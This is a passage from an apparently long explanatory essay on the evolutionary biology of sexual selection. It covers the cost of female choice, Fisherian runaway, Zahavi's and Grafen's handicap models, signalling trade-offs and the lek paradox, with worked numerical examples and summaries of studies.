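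How much fitness females lose by choosing is therefore crucial, but theorists long had little data on it. In 2004, Mead and Arnold could list no measurements of how strongly natural selection acts directly on preferences. Mark Kirkpatrick and Nick Barton had argued in 1997 that indirect selection on preferences is usually weak, so that even a modest direct loss of fitness from choosing would overwhelm it. David Houle and Alexey Kondrashov replied that females could evolve more specific preferences that avoid such losses.

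### Paying for the search

In most of these models, having a preference lowers a female's fitness, even if she never acts on it. *The evolution of mating preferences for genetic attractiveness and quality* (Henshaw, Fromhage and Jones, 2022) instead assumes that preferences don't lower fitness but looking at more males does. Its simulations followed populations of 1,000 animals, usually for a million generations, and let four kinds of trait evolve: males' investment in several ornaments, females' preferences for those ornaments, females' search effort, and quality, meaning an animal's ability to acquire resources and turn them into offspring or ornaments.

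Females could not see quality directly, only ornaments, which came in three types. A Fisherian ornament was arbitrary, so a given investment produced the same size in every male. A handicap ornament also kept growing with investment, but a high-quality male got a larger one for the same loss of survival. An indicator ornament depended on quality too, but reached nearly its full size with a small investment. The formula for size was

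T = [1 + d(q − q̄)] × (1 − e^(−bx))/b,

where x is the male's investment, q his quality and q̄ the average quality. The number d is 0 for Fisherian ornaments and 1 for the other two types, and b is 10 for indicators and 1 for the others. At an investment of 0.5, for example, every male has a Fisherian ornament of size 0.39. The same investment in a handicap gives a size of 0.59 to a male whose quality is half a unit above average and 0.20 to one half a unit below. A male's chance of surviving to breed fell with the square of his total investment, so an investment of 0.5 cost him a quarter of it.

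A female with search effort m compared 1 + m males on average, and her fecundity was proportional to q(1 − km²), where k is the search cost. A search effort of 5 therefore meant comparing about six males, which lowered her fecundity by 0.25 per cent if k was 0.0001 and by 25 per cent if k was 0.01.

When all the ornaments were Fisherian, females largely stopped searching once the search cost k rose above about 0.0001, and ornaments stayed negligible. When all were handicaps, females searched less as k rose but kept searching even at 0.01. Information about quality thus allowed searching to persist at a cost about a hundred times higher. Arbitrary ornaments could still survive a small search cost, without the bias in ornament mutations that earlier models with costly preferences had needed.

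Henshaw and colleagues then put five Fisherian and five handicap ornaments in the same population. The handicaps kept females searching, and the Fisherian ornaments became exaggerated too, even at costs of choice under which they could not have persisted alone. Henshaw and colleagues call this piggybacking, because a female that has already gathered several males to compare their handicaps can consider another ornament at no extra cost. An arbitrary ornament can therefore occur in a species whose females search hard, but it suggests that something else about the males makes the search worthwhile. This could be a handicap or a direct benefit such as a good territory, though the simulation did not include direct benefits.

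Chance also affected the outcome. While no male had a particular ornament, females' preferences for it drifted at random, so a strong preference could already exist when the ornament first appeared. But in 200 runs with eleven ornaments that differed only in how much they depended on quality, those that depended on it most were exaggerated most often. In other runs, ornaments that females noticed more easily were also exaggerated more often. Whether females preferred handicaps or indicators depended on which type the researchers had made more noticeable.

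Even a preference for a handicap spread partly because it produced attractive sons. Henshaw and colleagues followed one handicap ornament for 1,000 generations and measured selection on the preference gene separately in females and males. The gene benefited in females from occurring with genes for high quality, and in males from occurring with genes that won matings. The two effects were about equally strong in this single run.

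Some of the assumptions favour arbitrary ornaments. Every female was sure of at least one suitor, so choosiness never left her without a mate. New ornaments also appeared only in males. Henshaw and colleagues think most new ornaments in nature probably appear in both sexes at first, and that the burden on females would hurt Fisherian ornaments most.

### Fashions that keep changing

Choice loses its value once all males look alike, a problem related to the lek paradox. Ryabko and colleagues tried to avoid it by letting the favoured ornament keep changing. They imagine that someone pins a picture of the ideal male to a tree and occasionally replaces it with a different one. Any changing feature of the environment that all females can observe, such as the weather, could in principle serve the same purpose. After each change, few males match the new ideal, and females that choose by it gain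 by having sons that match it.

The simulated population had 2,000 animals, and each male's ornament consisted of 100 features that could each take two forms. Some females mated at random, without penalty. The others chose the male closest to the current ideal, and as a penalty for choosing, a fixed share of them died before breeding. The choosy females spread from nothing even when more than 25 per cent of them died, and once common they could persist despite losses of over 35 per cent.

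The result depends heavily on how many males each female could compare. The table gives the highest death rate at which followers still made up at least half of the females after 5,000 generations.

| Males compared | Highest death rate among followers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 20 | 37% |
| 100 | 46% |

In the simulation, comparing 100 males cost a female no more than comparing two, whereas in Henshaw and colleagues' model the added cost of comparing more males stopped the search for arbitrary ornaments. Ryabko and colleagues acknowledge that costs as high as those they simulated are not biologically plausible, and they do not try to identify a suitable cue in any real species. But they show that an arbitrary preference can in principle persist despite a large cost if something keeps renewing the differences between males.

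### Looking for the genetic covariance

The Fisher process predicts a genetic covariance between male ornaments and female preferences. Researchers can test for it by breeding from males with large ornaments in one line of animals and from males with small ones in another. If the females' preferences also diverge, although nobody selected for them, the two traits must be genetically linked in some way. Gerald Wilkinson and Paul Reillo did this in 1994 with stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks, and found that female choice responded to selection on the males. Another approach compares relatives, such as fathers' ornaments with their daughters' preferences. In sticklebacks, Theo Bakker reported a positive genetic correlation in 1993. Mead and Arnold list further estimates, including one from Anne Houde's selection on the colour patterns of male guppies.

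*Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) cites other studies, on red jungle fowl, collared flycatchers and the fruit fly *Drosophila montana*, in which the covariance was absent or lower than expected. These results are still consistent with the Fisher process, since Xu and colleagues' calculations suggest that the covariance should often be small, and a small covariance is hard to detect. But they count against a strong runaway in these species, because that would need a large covariance.

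Finding a genetic covariance between preference and ornament in sticklebacks shows that one part of Fisher's mechanism is present, but not that the ornament is arbitrary. Females that choose by an ornament create this covariance whether or not the ornament reflects quality. Mead and Arnold therefore consider it misleading to treat the Fisher process and choice for good genes as alternatives.

The covariance may also depend on the conditions in which biologists measure it. Ingleby, Hunt and Hosken (2013), in *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons*, paired females from 20 inbred lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* with males from eight other lines, in 2,239 trials. They kept the adult females at either 23 or 25 degrees. This small difference changed how willing females were to mate, and the effect varied between lines. A correlation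 measured at one temperature may therefore not hold at another. However, all the lines ranked the males in much the same order, and the females differed more in how readily they mated than in which males they preferred.

Han, Robledo-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of genetic link in *Unraveling mate choice evolution through indirect genetic effects*. They observed 826 encounters between field crickets of known ancestry. Males also choose mates in this species, and they measured a female's attractiveness partly by how soon males began to sing to her. Genes that made females attractive tended to occur with genes for large testes in males, so a male that mates with an attractive female may have attractive daughters and sons whose sperm compete well. They suggest that this could lead to a runaway, but it is not a direct test of Fisher's prediction, because the correlation is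 between attractiveness and testis size rather than between a preference and an ornament.

### Runaway through social experience

Another explanation for the missing covariance, from Bailey and Moore, is that a female's preference may depend on the males she has met. In the field cricket *Teleogryllus oceanicus*, females become choosier after hearing attractive songs. In some populations, a mutation has silenced many of the males, so the songs a young female hears depend on the genes of the males around her.

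Let Ψ (the Greek letter psi) be the amount by which a female's preference rises for each extra unit of ornament in the males she meets. If selection enlarges the average ornament, females meet showier males and raise their standards, which strengthens selection for the ornament, even if no gene for preference has changed in frequency. Bailey and Moore replace Lande's condition for a runaway with

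B/G + Ψ > slope of the line.

A large enough Ψ can therefore start a runaway when B is zero. In the invented birds, where the slope is 0.01, each extra centimetre of tail would have to raise a female's preference by more than 0.01. Social experience could also start the process, because an ornament that at first spreads only by helping males survive would raise preferences as it spread.

When Ψ is negative, meeting showy males makes females less choosy, and a runaway needs more genetic covariance than it otherwise would. Estimates for different populations of the cricket range from about −0.6 to 0.4, so experience may promote a runaway in some places and hinder it in others. Bailey and Moore found only three studies that had estimated Ψ in the context of sexual selection.

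Social experience does not remove the problem of costs either. When Bailey and Moore added a cost of preference and mutations that damage the ornament, the balance point was the same as without social effects, though a positive Ψ made the cycles around it wider. Their model also makes a finding of no covariance harder to interpret, because it could mean either that preferences spread through experience or that no runaway is taking place. Only measuring Ψ could help distinguish the two.

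### Should biologists assume that ornaments are arbitrary?

The ornithologist Richard Prum argued in 2010 that Lande and Kirkpatrick's model should be the null hypothesis for ornaments, the explanation biologists accept until evidence rules it out. Anyone who claims that an ornament carries information would then have to demonstrate it. He objected that many biologists assume an ornament signals good genes and keep looking for the benefit when tests fail to find one. In his 2017 book *The Evolution of Beauty*, he called the arbitrary process "Beauty Happens" and argued that it occurs throughout the animal kingdom.

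The biologist Jerry Coyne agrees that researchers have adopted good-genes explanations too uncritically. But in *A new review (and critique) of Richard Prum's book on sexual selection* (2018), on his blog Why Evolution Is True, he rejects the idea that the runaway model makes no assumptions and so should be the default, or null, model. The work on costs supports Coyne, because the runaway model works only if choosing has no cost. Coyne also objects that, by Prum's own account, the null model can be neither proved nor disproved. He thinks it is too early to say which process dominates, and allows that Prum may be right.

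Gerald Borgia and Gregory Ball, who study mate choice in bowerbirds, are harsher. In a review that Why Evolution Is True quotes at length, they write that textbooks already feature the runaway model prominently despite a lack of evidence, and suggest that biologists turn to better-supported models. They also reject Prum's claim that adopting his null model would help separate evolutionary biology from its past links with eugenics. They argue that evidence should decide between hypotheses, and that mate choice is an individual's freedom, whereas eugenics is a restriction imposed by the state.

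Prum's demand for evidence that an ornament is informative is reasonable, even if his default is not, because females' preference for an ornament does not show that it is informative. But anyone who believes the ornament is arbitrary must still explain why females keep choosing by it. They could show, for example, that comparing males barely lowers females' fitness, or that females already compare males for another reason.

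## Displays as honest signals of quality

Females would have a reason to keep comparing males if ornaments showed which males were strong and healthy. But weak males also gain matings by looking strong. If they could grow long tails as easily as strong males, long tails would spread among them, and females couldn't use tail length to tell strong males from weak ones. Anyone who thinks ornaments are honest signals therefore has to explain what stops weak males from cheating.

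### Zahavi's test

Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, argued that an ornament can be an honest signal of quality because it harms survival. He compared the ornament to a test. A male with a long tail has fed himself and escaped predators in spite of it, so a female can infer something about his quality from his survival. A longer tail is a harder test, so the average quality of the survivors rises with tail length, although two males with equally long tails may still differ in ways the female can't detect.

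Darwin and Fisher had also thought ornaments harm survival, but they saw the harm as a by-product. Zahavi thought sexual selection worked only by favouring traits that lower survival. He admitted that a peahen would do better to choose an equally good male without a train, if she could recognise one. She accepts the male with the train because she can be surer of his quality. But he may help her less, and her sons inherit his tendency to put resources into display. Zahavi thought the preference would last as long as the gain from a better mate outweighed these losses.

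He did not believe that females would follow an uninformative ornament for long. He argued that females judge males by voice, colour, movement and shape, so a female who kept relying on one feature after it stopped indicating quality would end up with worse mates than females who relied on the others. Henshaw and colleagues' later simulations of piggybacking suggest that he was too confident, because arbitrary ornaments persisted alongside informative ones.

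Zahavi's examples went well beyond plumage. Kittiwakes, gulls that nest on cliffs, fight fiercely for sites in the middle of the colony while many well-protected sites stand empty, and the birds in the middle breed more successfully. Zahavi suggested that winning a central site had become a test of quality, and a relevant one, since these birds must compete with one another for food. He expected handicaps in general to test whatever ability matters most to the chooser. He thought females could judge drab males by watching them for longer instead, which would explain why warblers whose sexes look alike take longer to pair than warblers with colourful males. He offered these as possible interpretations, not as proof.

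### Sons who inherit the handicap

An invented example shows two weaknesses in the argument. Suppose half of young males are strong and half are weak, and that 80 per cent of the strong and 40 per cent of the weak survive to breed. Two-thirds of the survivors are then strong. If a long tail halves every male's chance of surviving, to 40 and 20 per cent, two-thirds of the survivors are still strong, so a female learns nothing extra from the tail. The tail is informative only if it reduces weak males' survival by a larger proportion. If it instead lowers each group's survival by 30 percentage points, to 50 and 10 per cent, five-sixths of the survivors are strong.

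The other weakness is that a female who picks a better male can end up with fewer surviving young. Suppose, generously, that all the young inherit their father's quality and only sons inherit his tail. If she mates with a plain male, 67 per cent of her young survive on average. If she mates with a long-tailed male from the second case, 73 per cent of her daughters survive but only 43 per cent of her sons, or 58 per cent overall. Her sons could make up the difference by attracting more females, but then she benefits from their attractiveness, as in the Fisher process.

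The biologist John Maynard Smith raised the problem of the sons in 1976. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019), a history and critique of the idea, describes three early mathematical models that failed to support Zahavi, including one in which daughters escaped the handicap. Richard Dawkins objected that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. Kirkpatrick concluded in 1986 that the mechanism does not work. Pomiankowski found that it sometimes could, for instance if the harm from the ornament did not simply multiply with the harm from poor genes, which is how subtracting differs from halving in the example.

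By then Zahavi had published a better version. In a two-page letter in 1977, he proposed that males adjust the size of their ornament to their own quality, and that an ornament of a given size harms a strong male less than a weak one. A weak male then grows a short tail instead of growing a long one and dying of it.

### Grafen's model

Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modeled this idea as a game. Each male has a quality q, which he cannot change and females cannot see. He chooses a level of display a, and females use it to estimate his quality as p. He need not be aware of his quality or his display, because selection shapes the rule that matches one to the other. A female loses fitness if she rates a male too high or too low. Grafen looked for a pair of rules, one for displaying and one for judging, such that no male or female could do better by switching to a different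 rule.

More display lowers a male's fitness if females' opinion of him stays the same, and a better opinion raises it. Under some technical assumptions, a stable and honest pair of rules exists if

(fitness lost through slightly more display) ÷ (fitness gained from a slightly higher estimate)

is smaller for better males. This is the differential-cost condition.

Grafen also reasoned in the opposite direction, starting from a stable system in which females judge male quality by some display. The display must reveal quality, or females would ignore it, and selection will have corrected any consistent error in how they read it. A male who displayed slightly more would be rated higher, so if he still does best not to, the extra display must reduce his fitness by at least as much as the higher rating would raise it. A better male does display more, so the extra display must harm him less relative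 to what he gains. Grafen concluded that any stable signal of this kind is honest, costly, and costlier for worse males.

In his worked example, a male's fitness is p³qᵃ. His quality q is his chance of surviving with the minimum display of 1, and each further unit of display multiplies that chance by q again. A male of quality 0.8 therefore loses 20 per cent of his remaining chance with each unit, and a male of quality 0.4 loses 60 per cent. The number of mates a survivor gets is proportional to p³, which is roughly what happens if each female takes the best of four males. If the worst male has a quality of 0.2, the honest display is a = 1 − 3 ln(ln q / ln 0.2), with these results:

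| Quality | Display | Chance of surviving | Mates if he survives (worst male = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 8.5% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 21% | 64 |

If the male of quality 0.4 copied the best male's display, he would attract eight times as many mates, but his chance of surviving to mate with them would fall by a factor of about 49. The best male displays so much because each male must display enough that a slightly worse one would lose more than he gained by copying him. The more ranks there are below a male, the more he must display. Grafen found that if the worst males are of low enough quality, the displays of the best have no upper limit.

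The model covers only what Grafen called persuasive signals, where the sender gains from a high rating whether or not the sender deserves it. Worker honeybees whose queen has mated only once have no conflict of interest, so Grafen expected their signals about food or hive temperature to be clear and require little effort.

### Why biologists saw a vindication

Grafen wrote in his abstract that his results vindicated Zahavi's major claims, and most biologists agreed. Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi publicly at a meeting of the Royal Society. Dawkins withdrew his objection in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*, and warned that "theories of almost limitless craziness can no longer be ruled out" by common sense. Collins's blog post *Conspicuous consumption as a handicap* explains that earlier models had mostly failed because they left out the fact that displays burden weaker males more,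 and that Maynard Smith later gave this reason for his own failure.

Economists already had a similar model. In 1973 Michael Spence showed that a degree can reveal a job applicant's ability even if the applicant learns nothing useful, provided that abler people can get one more easily. Spence shared a Nobel Prize in 2001 for his work on markets of this kind, and Penn and Számadó think the prize added to the prestige of Grafen's model.

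Grafen had shown how a display could be honest, but he had not answered Maynard Smith's objection about the sons, because he had not shown that a female gains by giving her sons a costly display. A companion paper did include genes, but in it the environment determined a male's quality, and females that chose good males benefited by having more young. Grafen also tried a version of the game in which females care about the viability a male has left after displaying, and found that display was still honest but less extreme. According to Penn and Számadó, a later model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson had an honest equilibrium only if females did not bear the cost of the display.

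### When display costs every male the same

Grafen sometimes summarised his condition by saying that the same signal costs a better male less. This is not strictly necessary, as a simple illustration shows. Suppose a male divides his quality between display and survival. His mating success is proportional to his display, and his chance of surviving is proportional to what is left, so

fitness = display × (quality − display).

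A male's fitness is highest when his display is half his quality. A male of quality 4 shows 2 and has a fitness of 2 × 2 = 4, and a male of quality 10 shows 5 and has a fitness of 5 × 5 = 25. A female can work out a male's quality exactly by doubling his display. If the weaker male exaggerates by showing 3, his fitness falls to 3 × 1 = 3.

Each unit of display uses up one unit of quality in both males, but the weaker male loses a larger share of what he has left. When he raises his display from 2 to 3, his mating success rises by half, but his remaining quality falls from 2 units to 1, so his fitness drops from 4 to 3. The same increase also raises the stronger male's mating success by half, but his remaining quality falls only from 8 units to 7, so his fitness rises from 16 to 21.

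Thomas Getty argued in 2006 that Grafen's summary holds only if costs and benefits are added together, whereas survival and mating success are multiplied. The illustration supports Getty's criticism of the summary, but it satisfies Grafen's full condition, which concerns the ratio of cost to gain. The stronger male gains more from a high rating because he is more likely to survive to use it.

Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, show that this result holds for many other relationships between spending and success. If x₁ is mating success, x₂ is viability, and a prime marks the gain from one more unit of investment, a male who invests in both does best where

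x₁′/x₁ = x₂′/x₂.

A male divides his resources best between display and viability when one more unit put into display would raise his mating success by the same percentage as one more unit put into viability would raise his viability. Fromhage and Henshaw compare this to making a rectangle as large as possible, where it is rarely best to extend the long side while the other stays short. A male with more resources will therefore usually put more into both, and a female who sees only his display can infer how much he had.

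This result depends on fitness being the product of mating success and viability. In one example, an investment u in display gives a mating success of 1.5u − 0.7u², and viability equals the resources left over. If fitness were the sum of the two, every male with enough resources would invest 0.36 in display, and females could not tell the males apart by their displays. Because fitness is the product, a male with 1 unit of resources does best by investing 0.43 in display, and a male with 2 units by investing 0.69.

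Honesty can still break down if each extra unit of resources put into survival improves it much more than the last. In another of Fromhage and Henshaw's examples, viability rises steeply once a male has put about one unit into it, and a male with no display still gets some matings. With the formulas they used, a male with 0.8 units does best by putting about 0.25 into display, while a male with 1 unit does best by putting in nothing. They consider such a steep rise unlikely when viability means the chance of surviving to adulthood, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, but less unlikely when it means the lifespan of animals that breed repeatedly.

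A male about to die has no future to protect, so he no longer has to balance display against survival. Fruit flies with parasites court more, and starved male sticklebacks turn brighter. A female who read these displays as signs of good condition would choose badly. Fromhage and Henshaw's model does not cover such males, because each male in it divides his resources only once. It also takes females' preference for large displays as given.

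### Honest displays that cost nothing

In all these examples, display has a high cost for the best males, but that cost may not be what keeps them honest. Another invented case separates cost from honesty. Display is either large or small, and any male gains 3 units of fitness if females take him for a strong one. The table shows which males would benefit from the large display as long as females trust it. A cost of −1 means that the display adds 1 unit to the male's fitness even if no female sees it.

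| Cost to a strong male | Cost to a weak male | Who profits from the large display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Strong males only |
| 0 | 5 | Strong males only |
| −1 | 5 | Strong males only |
| 2 | 2 | All males |
| 4 | 4 | No males |

The display is honest in the first three rows, although it has a cost for strong males only in the first. In the fourth row, it has a cost for all males, but females learn nothing from it and would soon stop trusting it. A cost to honest males is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Honesty depends on a weak male losing more than 3 if he cheats and a strong male losing less than 3 if he signals honestly.

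Several theorists established this for particular games from 1995 onwards. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved it for a broad class of games in which quality varies continuously. Let z be how much a male gets from the female, ẑ the amount that it is best for her to give a male of his quality, and B his benefit from it. They asked what further effect on his fitness, T, would make him do best by asking for exactly ẑ. If benefits and costs add up, the answer is

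T = D(q) − B′(z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …,

where B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of B at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. The second term cancels his temptation to ask for more. The third makes him lose by moving away from ẑ in either direction. When T is added to B, his fitness near the honest display is

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)².

D is the fitness an honest male of quality q loses or gains by displaying. It changes the value of all his options by the same amount, so it cannot affect which is best. D can be a loss, zero or a gain. Számadó and colleagues found that honest displays can also have no effect on fitness or increase it when survival and mating success multiply, although the terms are then no longer independent.

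Displays are costly at Grafen's equilibrium because he assumed that cost rises with the size of the display and that the worst males display at the minimum level, at no extra cost. If both assumptions are true, any display above the minimum must be costly. Both are reasonable for a tail, which takes material to grow and gets heavier with length. The 2023 proof refutes the claim that every honest signal must be costly, but it gives no reason to think that long tails cost nothing.

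In 1985, Magnus Enquist had already described honest signals with no production cost. In his game, two animals that want the same thing each give one of two signals before deciding whether to fight. Strong animals give one and weak animals the other. Animals of equal strength fight, and a weak animal flees from a strong one. A weak animal that gives the strong signal can scare off other weak animals, but strong ones will attack it. If those fights do enough harm, a weak animal does better to signal honestly. Grafen knew of this model and saw no conflict with his own, because he counted the fights that a signal provokes as part of its cost.

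### How much of the dispute is over a word

Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. They distinguish three meanings of "handicap": a display that lowers survival, a display that costs more than it needs to, and a display that is honest because it is costly.

The first meaning is hardly controversial, since Darwin already thought that some ornaments lower survival. The second is Zahavi's later view. In a 1997 book, he and Avishag Zahavi argued that signals evolve by a separate process, "signal selection", which favours waste, whereas ordinary selection favours efficiency. Penn and Számadó object that he never explained how this process works, and Grafen's model does not explain it either. In that model, every male displays the amount that maximises his fitness. If he displayed less, the matings he lost would outweigh anything he gained.

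Grafen wrote that honesty requires waste. In his model, this can only mean that males spend resources they could have kept if females could see quality directly. This is a loss to males as a group. Fromhage and Henshaw compare it to the height of trees, which grow tall largely because their neighbours do.

The strongest defence of costly signalling concerns the third meaning. Grafen, with Jay Biernaskie and Jennifer Perry, argued in 2014 that the theory is centrally about the potential cost of faking a signal, whether or not honest signals are costly. On this reading, the later proofs refute a claim that is not essential to the theory. Grafen had also written in 1990 that a signal could not work if it were equally costly to good and bad males, so he never thought that cost alone was sufficient. The defence is less convincing on whether cost is necessary, because he insisted in the same 1990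 paper that any trait that signals quality must be a handicap.

The two sides, then, largely agree that displays stay honest only if cheaters lose more than they gain by cheating. They disagree about whether to call this a handicap, which is a question of terminology. They also disagree substantively about whether to expect displays to be a heavy burden on honest males.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, propose replacing the handicap principle with signalling trade-off theory. An animal faces a trade-off when getting more of one thing, such as matings, means having less of another, such as years of life. They argue that displays are honest when strong and weak animals face different trade-offs, and can be dishonest when the trade-offs are the same. For example, an edible butterfly can mimic a poisonous one if the warning pattern is no harder for it to produce.

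An experiment on people supports the theory. Players were randomly assigned high or low quality, told which they had, and could send a weak or a strong signal to ask a partner for a resource. For high-quality players, the strong signal cost money, was free or earned a bonus. The experimenters separately varied whether exaggerating carried no penalty, the same penalty for everyone or a heavier penalty for low-quality players. Signals were honest when low-quality players faced the heavier penalty, even if the honest signal earned a bonus. Without that heavier penalty, charging high-quality players for the strong signal did not make signals honest.

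The experiment separates the cost of honesty from the cost of cheating more cleanly than any study of an animal's display could. It shows how people respond to such incentives, but because the experimenters set the pay-offs themselves, it doesn't show which incentives animals face. The theory is also hard to contradict. Számadó and colleagues say that every model they know of with honest signals and conflicting interests contains a trade-off of this kind, so finding one in an animal would hardly distinguish their theory from Grafen's.

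### What displays cost

The peacock's train may barely hinder movement, though Zahavi took it as obvious that the train endangers the male. In 2023, Számadó and colleagues cited a study in which males with longer trains took off faster than males with shorter ones. They added that the begging calls of young birds, another standard example, are far less costly than biologists often assume.

The take-off result is weak evidence about cost because it compares different males. Those with long trains may be stronger, which could hide the cost of the train, just as families with big houses often have big cars even though they cannot spend the same money on both. Grafen's model predicts that males with larger displays will have higher fitness overall. In his worked example, survival falls and then rises again as displays get larger, so comparing survival with display size could show a positive or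 a negative correlation. Comparing the same peacock's flight with and without his train avoids this problem, but it measures only the burden of carrying the feathers.

Many researchers have tested the handicap principle by measuring how much energy a display uses. Penn and Számadó point out that using energy is not the same as losing fitness. A bird that burns more energy in display may eat more and live just as long.

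These measurements don't test what keeps a display honest, because they describe males with their normal displays. To find out how a cheat would fare, a researcher has to enlarge the displays of both strong and weak males and see whether the weak ones lose more in survival relative to what they gain in matings. Møller's barn swallows with lengthened tails caught smaller prey, which shows that an exaggerated tail can be a burden, but this is only half of such a test. Számadó and colleagues acknowledge some evidence that displays burden weaker males more, citing Janne Kotiaho's 2001 review.

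They also claim that Andersson's widowbirds contradict the handicap principle, because males benefited from lengthened tails. Andersson's nest counts cannot support this conclusion, because they do not measure survival.

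## Why differences between males do not run out

An honest ornament helps a female only if males differ in something that she or her young can gain. On a lek, a display ground where males gather and females come to choose, a female gets only sperm from a male, so the difference has to lie in the males' genes. But female choice should gradually remove that difference. If each copy of a gene version multiplies its bearer's success by 1.1, that version rises from 50 to 99 per cent of all copies in about fifty generations. Once nearly all males carry the best version of every gene, females have no reason to compare them, and even a tiny disadvantage to choosing should end the preference. Yet females on leks are still choosy, which biologists call the lek paradox.

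The paradox is a contradiction in sexual selection theory only if selection removes genetic differences faster than anything restores them. *Explaining sex*, which proposes a rival theory of courtship as bargaining over the rearing of young, treats it as one, but breeding data suggest that this condition does not hold. Rowe and Houle (1996), in *The lek paradox and the capture of genetic variance*, cite Houle's earlier survey of life-history traits, such as fecundity. The genetic standard deviation of these traits averaged slightly more than 10 per cent of the mean, a larger share than for body measurements. If fitness rises in proportion to such a trait, selection can improve the trait by about 1 per cent (0.1²) per generation. Pomiankowski and Møller (1995) found that ornaments also vary more genetically than comparable traits not used in mate choice.

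Biologists had overlooked this variation partly because they focused on heritability, the share of a trait's total variation that is genetic. Life-history traits do vary genetically, but their heritability is low because the environment adds so much variation of its own.

### An ornament that depends on many genes

Rowe and Houle's explanation starts from condition, the pool of resources an individual has available to spend on its traits. While a tail is short and cheap, its length need not depend on condition. Once sexual selection has made it long and costly, males in good condition can afford more of it than males in poor condition. Rowe and Houle write the size of the ornament as

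T = a + bC,

where C is condition, a is a baseline that does not depend on condition, and b is the ornament's sensitivity to condition. They assume that different genes affect each of the three. The genetic variance of the ornament is then approximately

G_T ≈ G_a + b̄²G_C + C̄²G_b,

where each G is the genetic variance of the quantity in its subscript and a bar marks an average.

Suppose average condition is 10 units with a genetic variance of 1, so its genetic standard deviation is 10 per cent of the mean. The baseline tail is 5 centimetres long. Before sexual selection, sensitivity is zero and the baseline has a genetic variance of 0.04. Female choice then halves the variance due to the tail's own genes (those for baseline and sensitivity together) to 0.02. The table shows what happens as sensitivity rises.

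| Sensitivity (b) | Average tail (cm) | Variance from the tail's own genes | Variance from condition | Total | Genetic standard deviation as share of average tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 15 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 25 | 0.02 | 4 | 4.02 | 8.0% |

Selection has removed half of the variation in the genes that build the tail, but tails vary a hundred times as much as before, almost entirely because males differ in condition. Rowe and Houle call this process genic capture.

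Condition-dependent display solves the paradox only if the variation in condition lasts. Condition depends on finding food, digesting it, resisting disease and much else, so mutations in a large part of the genome can harm it. Suppose 1,000 genes affect condition, each gene copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per generation of mutating to a harmful version, and each harmful copy lowers fitness by 1 per cent. Animals have two copies of each gene, so a newborn gets 0.02 new harmful mutations on average. Selection removes about 1 per cent of the existing ones per generation. The two rates balance when the average animal carries two harmful copies, a state biologists call mutation-selection balance. If only ten genes affected condition, the average at balance would be 0.02 copies, and about 49 animals in 50 would carry none.

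Rowe and Houle expected sexual selection to leave the variance in condition largely unchanged, because selection already favoured good condition before females chose males by their tails. Sexual selection may reduce the variance more than they expected. If mate choice doubled the harm done by each mutation in the example, the average would fall from two copies to one. In *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity*, Pointer, Nash and colleagues (2026) found that strong sexual selection lowered the number of probably harmful mutations in flour beetles. But new mutations keep arising, so the number does not fall to zero.

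A female gains modestly from choosing a male with a longer tail. With a sensitivity of 2, a male whose tail is 2 centimetres longer than average has condition 10 per cent above average. If the whole difference is genetic, his young inherit half of it, or 5 per cent. If half of the variance in condition comes from the environment, their expected advantage is only 2.5 per cent.

Any ornament that becomes costly enough to depend on condition will start to reflect genetic quality, whatever first made females prefer it. Rowe and Houle therefore warn that condition dependence does not prove an ornament began as a handicap. They also suggest that genic capture could speed up the Fisher process, because a more variable ornament responds faster to selection and may become more strongly linked to the preference.

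### Starved males and inbred males

The theory combines two claims, that ornaments depend on condition and that they reflect genetic differences in condition. Researchers can test the first by changing the condition of similar males, for instance by underfeeding some of them, and seeing whether their ornaments change. This does not test the second claim, because differences caused by feeding are not genetic. The second claim needs evidence from relatives, inbred animals or known mutations.

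Rowe and Houle thought the first claim well established but had only indirect evidence for large genetic variance in condition. For example, they pointed to mutations that harm several life-history traits at once, as expected if the mutations affect a shared pool of resources. In *Genic capture and resolving the lek paradox*, Tomkins, Radwan and colleagues later complained that few researchers had tested the hypothesis rigorously and that the genetic basis of condition in particular had received little attention.

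Even short-term stress can affect mating. Balfour, Corliss and Shuker (2024), in *The role of condition on sexual selection in the seed bug*, kept some bugs without water for 24 hours and then watched 282 pairs. Males that had gone without water were slightly less likely to mate. Of the pairs that mated, 76 per cent did so within 15 minutes when both partners had had water, compared with 45 to 53 per cent in the other groups. The experiment did not identify any ornament that the lack of water had impaired.

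In the wild, where a male happens to display can create such differences. White-bearded manakins are small fruit-eating birds whose males each clear a patch of forest floor, called a court, and perform there. For *Fruit resources shape sexual selection processes in a lek mating system* (2024), Anderson, Cabo and Karubian filmed 20 courts on five leks in Ecuador and counted the ripe fruit within 10 metres. Males with more fruit nearby displayed more, and females visited the males that displayed more. The cause is uncertain because better males may have taken the courts with more fruit. But if fruit explains the pattern, males could go on differing indefinitely without choosy females getting better genes for their offspring.

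Pennell, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *The condition-dependence of male genital size and shape*, changed condition in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* through both diet and inbreeding. They cut the food of some developing flies by 40 per cent, and separately compared the sons of brother-sister matings with the sons of unrelated parents. Inbreeding lowers condition genetically because it exposes harmful mutations that a healthy second copy of the gene would otherwise mask. They measured the male's genital arch, which grips the female and affects his success in fertilising eggs. Poor food changed both the arch's size and its shape, but inbreeding reduced only its size, which shows that a trait can respond to poor diet without responding to harmful mutations.

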